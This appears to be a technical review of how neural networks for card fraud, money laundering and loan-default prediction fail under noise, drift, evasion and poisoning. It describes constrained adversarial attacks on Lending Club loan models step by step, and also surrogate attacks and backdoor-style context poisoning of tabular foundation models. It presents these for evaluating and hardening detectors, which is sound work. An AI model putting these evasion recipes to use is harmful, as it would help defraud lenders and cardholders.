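# Safety and reliability of neural networks for fraud, money-laundering and product-failure prediction on tabular data

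## The three prediction tasks and how their models fail

Tabular data are arranged in rows and named columns, usually with a mix of numbers and categories. Each row might describe a payment, an account or a machine. Banks train models on such tables to detect fraudulent card payments and accounts used to launder money, and manufacturers train them to predict which part will break. In each case the event is rare, missing it is expensive, and the mistake often harms someone other than the model's owner. Neural networks are one of several kinds of model that can make these predictions. How much a bank or manufacturer can rely on one depends on how it performs when inputs are noisy, when patterns change, and when someone alters the data to avoid detection.

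Financial firms have used neural networks to detect credit card fraud since at least 1992. One went into Citigroup's Fraud Early Warning system that year, according to *Building neural networks*, a chapter on how large financial firms build these models.

### One row from each task

| Task | One sample row (invented values) | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Amount €312; merchant type electronics; merchant abroad: yes; payments on this card in the past hour: 4 | The cardholder did not make this payment |
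| Money laundering | Account open 5 months; declared business café; 41 payments in, total €38,200; 39 payments out, total €37,900; cash share 35% | An investigation would find laundering |
| Product failure | Truck air compressor over one week: 61 running hours; mean temperature 74 °C; highest temperature 96 °C; 212 restarts | The compressor fails within 30 days |

A feature is a column in the form the model receives. The model gives each row a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold determines whether that score triggers an alert.

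What happens after an alert depends on the task. For card fraud, the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes five layers of control. Checks at the terminal and fixed blocking rules run within milliseconds, before the bank authorises the payment. Scoring rules and the trained model work in near real time and can block the card, which protects the next payment more than the current one. The last layer is human investigators. FICO's *Understanding Fraud Detection to Safeguard Financial Services in an Ever-Changing Threat Landscape*, a page from a vendor of fraud-detection software, describes how they contact the customer, then block or unblock the account or reissue the card. The response to a laundering alert is slower, because an analyst reads the account's history and may report the customer to the authorities. After a failure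 alert, the truck goes to the workshop.

The errors affect different people in each task. A false fraud alert gets a customer's card declined at the till, while a missed fraud leaves a customer with a payment to dispute and the bank or merchant with the loss. A bank that misses laundering has to answer to its regulator, but the victims of the underlying crime never appear in the data. A false laundering alert can lead the bank to close a café owner's account. For the compressor, a false alarm wastes a part and a day in the workshop, while a missed failure strands the driver and is more dangerous if the brakes depend on the air supply.

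### From a row to a score

A feed-forward network passes numbers from input to output in one direction, without loops, and the Fraud Detection Handbook describes it as the standard neural choice for tables. A very small one can score the card payment by hand. The first step puts the columns on a common scale: subtract the column's mean, divide by its standard deviation. If amounts average €60 with a standard deviation of €126, then €312 becomes *a* = 2.0. If cards average one payment in the past hour with a standard deviation of 2, four payments become *n* = 1.5. "Merchant abroad" becomes *m* = 1 for yes and 0 for no. (Merchant type would need several more columns, so the example drops it.)

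Two hidden units then each form a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, 0.8*a* + 1.0*m* − 1.0) = 1.6
- h₂ = max(0, −0.5*a* + 1.2*n* − 0.3) = 0.5

The output unit combines h₁ and h₂ into z = 1.5h₁ + 1.0h₂ − 4.0 = −1.1, and the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a score of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.20, the payment raises an alert. Networks in actual use have many more units but perform the same operations.

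Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step so that the scores for past rows move closer to the known outcomes. Fraud is so rare that a network can do well on this target while mostly ignoring fraud. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how fraud detectors hold up under attack, therefore gives fraud rows more weight than other rows when training its network, which has two hidden layers. This tends to push scores above the true frequencies, so a score of 0.25 need not mean a one-in-four chance of fraud.

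Gradient-boosted trees are the usual alternative to neural networks. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests (is the amount above €250? is the merchant abroad?) that lead to a leaf holding a number. Training adds hundreds of small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors, and the score is the sum of the numbers in the leaves reached. As the amount rises, this score changes only at split points, so it can stay the same from €260 to €300 and then jump, whereas the small network's score changes slightly with every euro.

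### The arithmetic of rare events

Recall is the share of true cases that a model catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a model with 80% recall catches 800 frauds. Even a 0.5% false positive rate produces 4,995 wrong alerts, because it applies to 999,000 harmless payments. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is then 800 / 5,795, or 13.8%.

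Suppose noise in the inputs now pushes more harmless payments over the threshold, raising the false positive rate to 1% while recall stays the same. False alerts rise to 9,990 and precision falls to 7.4%. An analyst who clears 50 a day would need 216 working days to get through all the alerts, instead of 116. Raising precision is hard, because for half of all alerts to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

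Accuracy is a misleading measure when fraud is this rare. A model that never flags anything is right about 999,000 payments in a million, so it is 99.9% accurate. The detector with 80% recall is only 99.5% accurate, even though it catches most of the fraud and the other model catches none.

Precision also depends on how common fraud is in the data, which varies widely across public datasets. Among the datasets that Zeng and colleagues use, fraud makes up 0.17% of one set of card payments and 3.5% of a set of online transactions. At 3.5%, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would reach a precision of 85%. Its precision would be much lower at a bank where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent.

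Precision and recall both change with the threshold. Lowering it from 1 to 0 traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve, PR-AUC, summarizes how well a model ranks the rare cases above the rest. A random ranking gets a PR-AUC of about 0.001 on the million payments. The more familiar ROC AUC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud ranks above a randomly chosen harmless payment. It is much less sensitive to the problem above, because raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% doubles the wrong alerts but is a tiny change on an axis that runs to 100%.

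Someone still has to choose the score threshold above which a case is flagged. *V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting corporate bankruptcy, uses the threshold that maximises F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on a held-back part of the data and applies it unchanged to the test data. F1 doesn't account for what each kind of error costs. The threshold also stays fixed when the model's scores shift, so a modest instability in the model can produce far more alerts.

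### Trees against networks, 2025 and 2026

The Fraud Detection Handbook says that gradient boosting and other tree-based models are the most widely used in industry, and that there is no reason to assume a plain feed-forward network would beat them on static data. Networks also take more tuning. The handbook still makes a case for them because a bank can update a network on the latest transactions without retraining from scratch, several institutions can average the weights of their networks without pooling customer data, and a simple average of a network and a tree model often detects more fraud than either alone.

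Recent benchmarks have narrowed the accuracy gap between neural networks and boosted trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost, a boosted-tree package, came first. When the researchers averaged several tuned versions of each model, the top three were two networks, TabM and RealMLP, and the tree package LightGBM. Mixtures of both families did better still, so the researchers consider the choice between them a false dichotomy. They suspect that practitioners stay with trees mostly because the code is better written and maintained. TabArena leaves out data with a time order and tables with more than 250,000 training rows, which excludes much of the data a large bank holds.

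A third type of model, the tabular foundation model, is a network pre-trained on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given labelled rows from a new table as context, it predicts the remaining rows without further training. *TabICLv2*, which presents one such model, claims that these models have overtaken boosted trees at the top of the benchmarks. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a post in the mindfulmodeler newsletter, reports a win rate of about 83% for the newest of them on the TabBench V2 benchmark. That win rate is based on data without time order and on accuracy, the measure that ranks the do-nothing model so highly.

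*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, found no clear winner. It collected 3,030 datasets and ran the models without tuning. On the 1,815 datasets that the foundation model TabPFN could handle, trees came first on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees also trained much faster. The datasets on which trees won had more skewed columns. The researchers attribute this to the way trees split, which uses only the order of the values, so a few enormous ones do little harm. Payment amounts are extremely skewed, which is a reason to prefer trees in fraud work, although an average over datasets from every industry is weak evidence for any one bank.

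*Beyond IID* (2026) comes closest to the conditions in a bank. It compares 11 models on 142 datasets and tests them according to how they would be used. An investigator who looks for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop new fraud has to test on transactions later than those in the training data, because a random sample would overstate the performance of models that pick up on the time period. Some tasks require all of a customer's rows to be in either the training data or the test data, for instance when the model judges a customer from a collection of transactions. This resembles the laundering task.

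Foundation models did well on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned trees and ordinary networks did better on larger datasets and on data grouped by customer or other entity, but only 22 of the datasets had more than 100,000 rows. Time order was not a significant handicap for foundation models once the analysis allowed for dataset size. Four of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models, so the findings unfavourable to those models run against their employer's interest.

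Tabular foundation models may have an advantage when the predicted event is rare. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reduced the share of loan defaults in six datasets in steps from 15% to 0.25%. The foundation models had the highest AUC throughout. TabPFN-3 retained about 92% of its starting AUC and CatBoost 88.7%, and at the lowest default rate CatBoost fell below logistic regression. But the experiment left tree-based models such as CatBoost with very few defaults to learn from. A bank with a million payments and a 0.1% fraud rate has 1,000 frauds, and it is not clear that these models would show the same weakness there.

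Erickson and colleagues and *Beyond IID* both score yes-or-no tasks by ROC AUC, so a model that ranks higher in their comparisons does not necessarily produce fewer false alerts. Neither comparison tests how predictions change when someone tampers with the row.

### Four ways to go wrong

Measurement error is the most ordinary cause of failure. For example, a temperature sensor reads two degrees high, a clerk mistypes an income, or a merchant code is missing. These errors are unintentional but not always random, since a faulty sensor can be wrong in the same direction for months.

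Drift is a change since training in the data or in their relation to the outcome, such as when customers start to shop abroad or fraudsters move to another kind of merchant. It can make a model fail even when every value in a row is correct, so inspecting a single row would not reveal it.

In an evasion attack, someone deliberately alters the record that a model is about to score, without changing the model itself. If the altered record gets a wrong prediction, it is called an adversarial example. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute which small change to each column moves the score most. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to search by trial and error. Boosted trees have no slope to follow, so Zeng and colleagues evaluate XGBoost, another boosted-tree package, mainly with black-box attacks. This complicates comparisons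 between model families, because a network that looks weaker under a white-box attack may only have faced a stronger test.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from. Fraud systems are exposed to this because, as FICO describes, the outcomes of investigations are used to retrain the model. A fraud that investigators wrongly clear can therefore become a training example of harmless behaviour. One such row hardly matters, but a steady supply of them, planted or accidental, trains the next version of the model to let that pattern pass.

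All four can first appear to the bank as a rise in missed fraud or in complaints, but they need very different remedies. A better sensor does not fix poisoned labels, and retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, makes poisoning worse if the recent data are the corrupted part.

### Stability, and the trouble with distance

Most research on noisy or altered inputs starts from one property. Write f(x) for the model's decision on record x, and d for some measure of distance between records. The model has perturbation stability at x, for a budget ε (epsilon), if

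f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The word "every" makes this a worst-case condition. A model fails it if even one combination of errors changes the decision, even when a thousand random errors do not. Where the condition holds, it protects against both measurement error and evasion up to size ε. It gives little protection against drift, which can move records much further and change the right answer, and none against poisoning, which replaces f with a different function.

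Stability is also not correctness. The model that never flags anything is perfectly stable at every ε.

The L∞ and L2 distances come from research on images. L∞ is the largest change in any single column, and L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes. They roughly suit photographs, because all pixels share one scale and a person sees the same picture if each pixel changes very little. They can mislead on tables, as the earlier card payment shows. If every standardised column is allowed to move by up to 0.1, the worst case lowers all three columns and the score falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The alert disappears, so the network is unstable at this record. But the altered record is impossible, with 3.8 payments in the past hour and a value of 0.9 in the yes-or-no column for whether the merchant is abroad. Of the three columns, only the amount can change by so little, and lowering it by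 the permitted €12.60 gives a score of 0.24, which still triggers the alert.

The budget also errs by excluding realistic changes. Three payments in the past hour instead of four would be ordinary, and that change lowers the score to 0.17, below the threshold. But it amounts to 0.5 in standardised units, five times what the budget allows, so the stability test never covers it. The budget is odd even for the amount, because it allows the same €12.60 change whether the purchase is €312 or a coffee that costs less than €12.60.

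Categorical columns cause further problems. Models usually receive them as a set of columns with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere, so every change of category has the same L2 distance, about 1.41, whether it is from electronics to computers or from electronics to funeral services. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that changes to numeric columns can fool a model at a much smaller distance, so a single distance limit treats the two kinds of column very unequally. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) adds that the usual optimisation methods cannot handle categories directly, and that the techniques for making models resistant to attack were designed for neural networks, while much work on tabular data uses other models.

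Columns also depend on one another. The compressor's mean temperature cannot exceed its maximum, and the café's incoming total must equal the sum of its 41 payments. Changing only one of these figures may create a record that no working system would produce.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes limiting an attacker's changes to the data mainly by what they cost the attacker and what the attacker stands to gain, rather than by how similar the altered data is to the original. It gives the example of a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, which cannot sensibly be called perceptible or imperceptible. This approach suits fraud but is less useful for errors from a worn temperature sensor, which nobody pays to cause. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks under attack, still measures similarity by L2 distance because nobody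 had compared the alternatives with one another or checked them against human judgement.

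## Attacks on credit-record models that respect the rules of the data

An altered record with 3.8 payments in an hour poses little risk to a bank, because a simple validity check would stop it before the model scored it. A fair test needs attacks that obey the rules of the data, which requires a table with documented rules. Public fraud tables rarely have them. A group at the University of Luxembourg, which has done much of the work on such attacks, tests them on loans, phishing addresses, hospital records and network traffic instead. For *TabularBench*, the group looked for public tables of real data with a yes-or-no outcome and known relations between columns, and found only five. The only financial one is LCLD, a set of 1,220,092 loans made through the American platform Lending Club.

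### The loan records and their rules

A model trained on LCLD uses the information available when a borrower requests a loan to predict whether the borrower will repay it. Lending Club wrote off about 20% of these loans, so write-offs are far more common than card fraud. The hypothetical attacker is a borrower who will default and alters the application so that the model predicts repayment. The data cover only applicants whom Lending Club accepted. The researchers split the loans at random into 915,000 for training and 305,000 for testing, so the results do not measure the effect of changes over time.

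A domain constraint is a rule that every valid record obeys. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four types. The first makes some columns immutable, meaning the attacker cannot change them. In LCLD these are the 19 features that Lending Club controls. A list of the columns that may change is called a mutability mask. The second type gives every column a lower and an upper bound, which for LCLD are the extremes in the training data. The third keeps whole numbers whole and categories within the permitted list. The fourth covers relations between columns, for example that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts.

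*TabularBench* lists 28 features and 9 constraints for LCLD, all of the constraints non-linear. The appendix to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists three linear and seven non-linear relations, and 47 input columns once categories are encoded. The open-accounts rule is linear. A rule that one column must equal the loan amount divided by annual income would be non-linear, and it is harder for an attack to satisfy during its search because the effect of changing the income depends on the current income.

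### Early attacks

LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues published in 2019, accounted for each feature's importance when altering a record, but it handled only continuous columns and ignored the relations between them. FENCE, by Chernikova and Oprea, first appeared the same year and modelled dependencies between features in network traffic. Simonetto and colleagues omit FENCE from their table of earlier attacks, although they take their botnet data from it. In 2022 the Luxembourg group published the gradient attack CPGD and the genetic search MOEVA, which both handle mixed column types and relations between columns.

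CPGD builds on projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard white-box attack on image models. The attacker computes how the model's loss, its error on the true outcome, changes with each column, and moves the record one step in the direction that raises the loss. If the record is now further than ε from the original, the attacker pulls it back to the nearest point within the budget, and then repeats the whole procedure:

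x(k+1) = P[ x(k) + η∇L(x(k)) ]

Here η is the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss and P the pull back into the budget, called the projection. Nothing in the formula refers to the rules of the data. CPGD adds them by subtracting a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity that the attack tries to raise:

L′(x) = loss(x) − sum of penalties(x)

If a record lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, the penalty is max(0, 12 − 10) = 2. With 9 open accounts, it is max(0, 9 − 10) = 0. Suppose raising the number of open accounts to 12 increases the model's loss from 0.4 to 1.9. The attack subtracts the penalty, so L′ is 1.9 − 2 = −0.1. This is lower than the original 0.4, so the gradient pushes the record back towards a valid combination.

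CPGD barely worked in the 2024 tests, and on LCLD it did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks. Its settings are probably part of the reason. With the ten iterations that Simonetto and colleagues allow, their formula makes each step a tenth the size of the last. For a budget of 0.5, the first three steps are 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, so the record can hardly change after the second. Their successor attack lowers accuracy by up to 81 percentage points more than earlier gradient attacks, but some of that gain may come from CPGD being badly tuned.

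### CAPGD, MOEVA and their combination

The successor is CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD). It keeps the penalty and changes most of the rest:

1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first start leads only to invalid records.
2. Compute the gradient of L′ and take a step, with an initial step size of twice ε.
3. Project the result back into the budget, then combine three quarters of this move with a quarter of the previous one. This momentum carries the search past small dips.
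4. Repair the record. Wherever a rule fixes a column by a formula, recompute that column from the others.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised L′, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint although the step size stayed the same.

The repair step works only for rules that are equations. If the attack changes a borrower's income, it can recompute the ratio of loan to income. But no formula determines how many open accounts a borrower with 10 accounts should have, so the attack must use the penalty to handle the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. Repair makes the attack much stronger on LCLD but barely affects it on the phishing and hospital data. On LCLD, a network called TabNet detects 30.4% of the bad loans under attack without repair and 6.3% with it.

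MOEVA (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack) uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works on boosted trees. It starts with a population of altered copies of a record, combines and mutates them, and scores the offspring on three objectives: how wrong the model's prediction is, how close the copy stays to the original, and how little the copy breaks the data's rules. It keeps the better copies for the next generation. The 2024 tests ran 100 generations of 100 offspring, or about 10,000 predictions for each record.

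CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD on every record first, then runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. An altered record counts as a success only if it obeys every rule, stays within the budget and causes a wrong prediction. Running the faster attack first saves time. Against one network on LCLD, CAA took 10 seconds, while MOEVA alone took 50. The two attacks also succeed on different records, so CAA succeeds on more records than either does alone.

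### Results on ordinary networks

The "robust accuracy" reported in the Luxembourg papers is recall under attack, because it is measured only on the class that the attacks target. In LCLD, that class is the loans that borrowers will not repay. A loan counts as caught if the model flags it and the attack finds no valid altered version that the model misses. A loan that the model misses without any alteration counts as an error. The clean score reported beside robust accuracy is ordinary recall on the same loans.

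The attack budget is an L2 distance of 0.5 throughout, and how large that is depends on how the columns are scaled. If each column runs from 0 to 1, an attack can move one column by half its range, or four columns by a quarter each. These are large changes for what is usually described as a slight alteration. But if the distance includes the category columns, the budget rules out any change of category.

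Simonetto and colleagues tested five networks. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that gives some inputs more influence depending on the others. RLN tunes a separate regularization penalty for each of its weights. VIME first learns from unlabelled rows. STG learns gates that exclude unneeded columns. The figures are recall on bad loans, in per cent.

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | No attack, after adversarial training | CAA, after adversarial training |
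|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, all five networks have recall between 66% and 70% on unaltered loans. Under CAA, four of them detect fewer than 8% of the bad loans, while STG still detects more than half. The usual test scores would not show a bank this difference. STG's gates may explain its resistance, since changing a column that the network does not use cannot help an attacker, but the published results do not isolate that effect.

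Even STG's score is only an upper limit on its worst-case recall. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the attack's distance budget to 1.0, recall fell to 38.5%, but when they raised it to 5.0, recall went back up to 48.9%. The higher figure cannot be the true worst case, because every record within a distance of 1.0 is also within 5.0, so the search did worse in the larger space. A better attack could lower any of these figures, and only a proof of stability could rule that out.

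An attack that ignores the rules of the data makes models look more robust than they are. LowProFool lowered recall on LCLD by at most 0.3 points, so a tester who saw only that result would conclude that all five networks were safe. *TabularBench*, which extended the comparison to more than 200 models, found no relation between robustness with and without domain constraints among models with ordinary training. An unconstrained test therefore does not show which of these models best resist attacks that respect the constraints.

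The benchmark also trained the networks on a mix of real and synthetic rows. No method of generating the synthetic rows was best in every case. The simplest method, which combines half the columns of one row with half of another from the same class, often beat much more complex ones.

### Training on attacked records

Adversarial training is the usual defence, and the last two columns of the table show it at its best and worst. Instead of fitting the network's weights θ to past records as they are, it makes the loss small on the most damaging permitted version of each record:

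minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice each round of training generates new altered records by running an attack such as PGD on the current network, adds them to the training data with their true labels, and updates the weights.

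With the defence, TabTransformer's recall on bad loans under attack rose from 7.9% to 70.3%, and its recall on unaltered loans also rose. RLN gained slightly more under attack, rising from 0.0% to 63.0%. But STG, the most robust network before the defence, fell to a recall of 15.6% even without an attack, and TabNet predicted repayment for everyone. Because the defence helped some networks and badly harmed others on the same data, it needs checking each time it is applied.

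Recall alone is not enough for that check, because a model that rejects every applicant has perfect recall, and no attack can lower it. On HELOC, a table of homeowners' credit histories, the adversarially trained TabNet flagged everyone and scored 100% both with and without an attack. Bank staff would notice this at once, but if training on attacked records made a model only somewhat more likely to reject people, the result could look like an improvement. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore include precision or the false positive rate.

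### Foundation models under attack

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the same attacks on TabPFNv2 and TabICL. In the experiments, each model's context could hold at most 10,000 of the 915,000 training loans. The researchers drew ten samples, with and without balancing the two classes, and kept the one that worked best on validation data. They set the attack budget at 0.5 for testing and 0.3 for defensive training, so every defence was tested against larger changes than it had been trained on.

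TabPFNv2 detected 59.7% of the bad loans without an attack and 9.0% under CAA. TabICL's rate fell from 59.6% to 10.2%. The first version of the paper reported rates under CAA of 7.5% for TabPFNv2 and 12.5% for TabICL, a wider gap that hardly changes the conclusion. STG scored 52.6% in the same study.

Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones holds on the loan data only against STG and a random forest. The random forest, which averages many independently grown trees, kept 27.5% under attack, while XGBoost fell to 10.3% and the other four networks to between 0% and 5.6%. The foundation models ranked around the middle, and most models did poorly. A bank that replaced XGBoost with TabPFNv2 would lose some recall on unaltered loans (XGBoost caught 67.9%) and would be about as exposed to attack as before.

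Testing with CAPGD alone badly understates how vulnerable these models are. TabICL still caught 82.9% of phishing addresses under CAPGD, which would suggest decent robustness, but only 20.2% under CAA. Gradients seem to be a poor guide to where these models fail, so a tester who uses only a gradient attack may approve a model that a slower search would break.

Foundation models offer two things to harden. The first is the weights, through adversarial training as before. The second is the context. Djilani and colleagues call their method for the context adversarial in-context learning. It leaves the weights alone and looks for changes to the context rows that make the model's predictions harder to overturn:

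1. Split the context rows into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and attack its rows, with the other four parts as the context.
3. Put the attacked rows back in place of the originals, with their true labels.
4. Do the same for each part, then split the rows afresh and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.
5. Keep the context that gave the best results under attack on validation data.

Each attack starts from the clean row, so the changes never add up to more than 0.3. The finished context contains bad loans disguised as good ones but labelled as bad, so the model can compare a disguised application with them.

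The results on LCLD, again as recall in per cent:

| Model | Defence | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | Weights, trained on CAA | 62.7 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | Context, attacked with CAPGD | 55.8 | 42.0 | 14.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | Context, attacked with CAA | 60.4 | 49.3 | 41.2 |
| TabICL | None | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| TabICL | Weights, trained on CAA | 54.4 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
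| TabICL | Context, attacked with CAPGD | 58.8 | 47.1 | 20.8 |
| TabICL | Context, attacked with CAA | 60.3 | 51.2 | 39.6 |

Changing the context with CAA roughly quadrupled recall under attack and barely reduced performance on clean data. TabPFNv2's precision on the full test set went from 33.9% to 33.4%, so the gain did not come from rejecting more applicants indiscriminately. Retraining the weights improved recall under attack much less. The researchers suggest that these models depend more on their context than on their weights when adapting to a new task, which fits the results.

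The attack used in training matters just as much. A TabPFNv2 context hardened with CAPGD is fairly robust to CAPGD, at 42.0%, but drops to 14.7% against CAA. Contexts hardened with CAA could show a similar drop if someone devised a stronger attack, and no result so far rules this out.

Djilani and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges, under five assumptions. They assume that replacing a row with its attacked version lowers the loss under attack on average, which is most of what one would want proved. They also assume smoothness, which may fail in practice because they found TabPFNv2 numerically unstable at times. Convergence would mean only that the context stops changing, and the final context could still be a poor one.

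How adversarially trained foundation models compare with ordinary networks trained the same way depends on the version of the paper. In the first version, STG had a robust accuracy of 81.5% on LCLD, compared with 79.5% for TabTransformer and 37.2% for the better foundation model. The revised results give STG a robust accuracy of 13.4%, with a recall of 16.7% before any attack. The lower figure is more credible because it agrees with the collapse in the 2024 tests. TabTransformer is the best adversarially trained model on LCLD in the revised results, at 69.9%.

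TabTransformer's lead on LCLD does not carry over to other credit data. On HELOC, the adversarially trained TabTransformer classified only 2.4% of its cases correctly under CAA, compared with 35.4% for TabPFNv2 and 40.8% for TabICL with hardened contexts. The in-context defence was never the best on LCLD, but its results varied much less across the datasets, so a bank with no time to test ten combinations might reasonably prefer it.

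### Attacks that transfer to trees

Records altered to fool one model often fool others. An attacker can therefore develop them on a substitute model, or surrogate, and submit them to the real target. This matters for boosted trees, which have no gradient to follow. The first version of the paper by Djilani and colleagues tests this on every pairing of its nine models.

Loans altered to fool TabPFNv2 cut XGBoost's recall from 67.9% to 33.4% and the random forest's from 64.6% to 32.2%. TabPFNv2 is a convenient surrogate for an attacker with little data and little skill, because it needs only some labelled rows. Loans altered to fool VIME lowered recall further, to 10.2% for XGBoost and 6.5% for the random forest.

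In the earlier comparison, the random forest looked like the second most robust of the nine models because it kept 27.5% under direct attack. Records made to attack a neural network cut that figure by more than three quarters. The direct attack on a tree model uses only MOEVA, since CAPGD cannot run on one, and MOEVA evidently missed many valid records that would have worked. Some of the apparent robustness of trees therefore comes from weak attacks. Tests of a tree model should also include records made for several networks, which takes almost no extra work once those records exist.

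STG was more robust here too. No attack using a surrogate brought it below 59.8%, so the direct attack remains the most damaging one found. Records altered to fool STG had little effect on the other models.

### Whether an attacker needs to see inside the model

Most of the results above assume white-box access to the lender's model, which borrowers do not have. Djilani and colleagues agree that few real attackers would have it, but defend the assumption as the hardest case for the defender. Their experiments also leave out other obstacles. *TabularBench* points out that a lender computes some columns internally, by methods the applicant never sees, and that a monitoring system can quarantine a record that breaks a rule the applicant did not know about. An attacker who has to guess the rules would have many attempts quarantined.

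The white-box assumption is more plausible for foundation models. Anyone can download the pre-trained weights of TabPFNv2 or TabICL, so a bank that uses one keeps only its context rows secret. Djilani and colleagues measured how much this secrecy protects the model by attacking a copy that had different context rows, then submitting the altered loans to the original.

| Attacker's context | TabPFNv2, recall in % | TabICL, recall in % |
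|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| A tenth of the bank's context rows | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| 10,000 other loans from the same source | 32.6 | 27.9 |
| The bank's exact context | 9.2 | 10.1 |

Secrecy helps, but an attacker with enough similar loans still makes the model miss about half of the bad loans it would have caught. A large number of similar loans was more useful to the attacker than a small part of the real context. Most banks, unlike Lending Club, don't make their records public, so the second row is probably a better estimate for them. However, the scores varied considerably with the sample, by around 12 points for TabICL.

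An attacker also does not need the target model's weights if the model returns probabilities. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate a target model's probabilities, ran a gradient attack with momentum on the imitation, and submitted the altered rows to the target. They tested XGBoost, TabICL and TabPFN-2.5, a later model than the one the Luxembourg group attacked. In most settings, the altered rows fooled the targets more often than random noise of the same size. This comparison is a useful control because it helps distinguish vulnerability to a deliberate attack from sensitivity to random changes.

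This only partly answers the objection for lending. The data were network traffic, and the attack could change every column and ignored the relations between columns, so Nassiri and colleagues do not claim that all the altered rows could occur as real traffic. A loan applicant normally learns the decision and perhaps an interest rate, not a probability, and cannot submit thousands of applications to train an imitation of the lender's model. A broker who handles many applications, or a bank employee, is a more plausible attacker than a single borrower.

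### Later models and corrupted contexts

In the same experiments, Nassiri and colleagues also tampered with the context, which a foundation model uses in place of training data. They gave ten of 2,000 context rows a fixed marker and the label "benign". TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious rows with that marker as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on other rows hardly changed, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem. However, the marker was crude, setting the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their mean, and a bounds check of the kind used for LCLD might well catch it.

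Wrong labels without a marker, as when a bank's investigators clear real frauds by mistake, did far less harm. With 10% of the malicious context rows in one dataset relabelled as benign, both models were still more than 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate and TabICL 88.2%. A bank can't assume the same tolerance for wrong labels, because this dataset is easy to classify and has equal numbers of malicious and benign rows, while fraud data are harder and imbalanced. An attacker who could choose only which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context did not consistently reduce accuracy, even when choosing a fifth of them.

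Broad corruption of the data is also a milder test than CAA. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of corruption, and TabPFN had the higher average score under each. Most of its lead was already present on the uncorrupted data, where it scored 0.854 and XGBoost scored 0.828. Under the most damaging corruption, TabPFN lost 0.098 and XGBoost 0.091, and the difference between their scores was no longer statistically clear. These results give a bank some reassurance about messy inputs, but much less about applicants who choose their changes to exploit the model's weaknesses.

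## FraudBench: one fraud detector judged by three test protocols

The Luxembourg attacks keep a loan application valid while they search for a version that fools the model. Many testers are less careful. They let the attack change any column and check the rules afterwards, if they check them at all. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much this choice matters, by running the same attack on the same network under different protocols. On loan records, the number of successful valid attacks went from about 4 to more than 2,800. (Maniscalchi (2023) gave the same name to an unrelated framework for comparing fraud detectors.)

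### Data, models and attack

| Dataset | Rows | Columns after encoding | Positive cases | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | Card payments |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% | Online payments |
| LCLD | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20.0% | Lending Club loans |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments |

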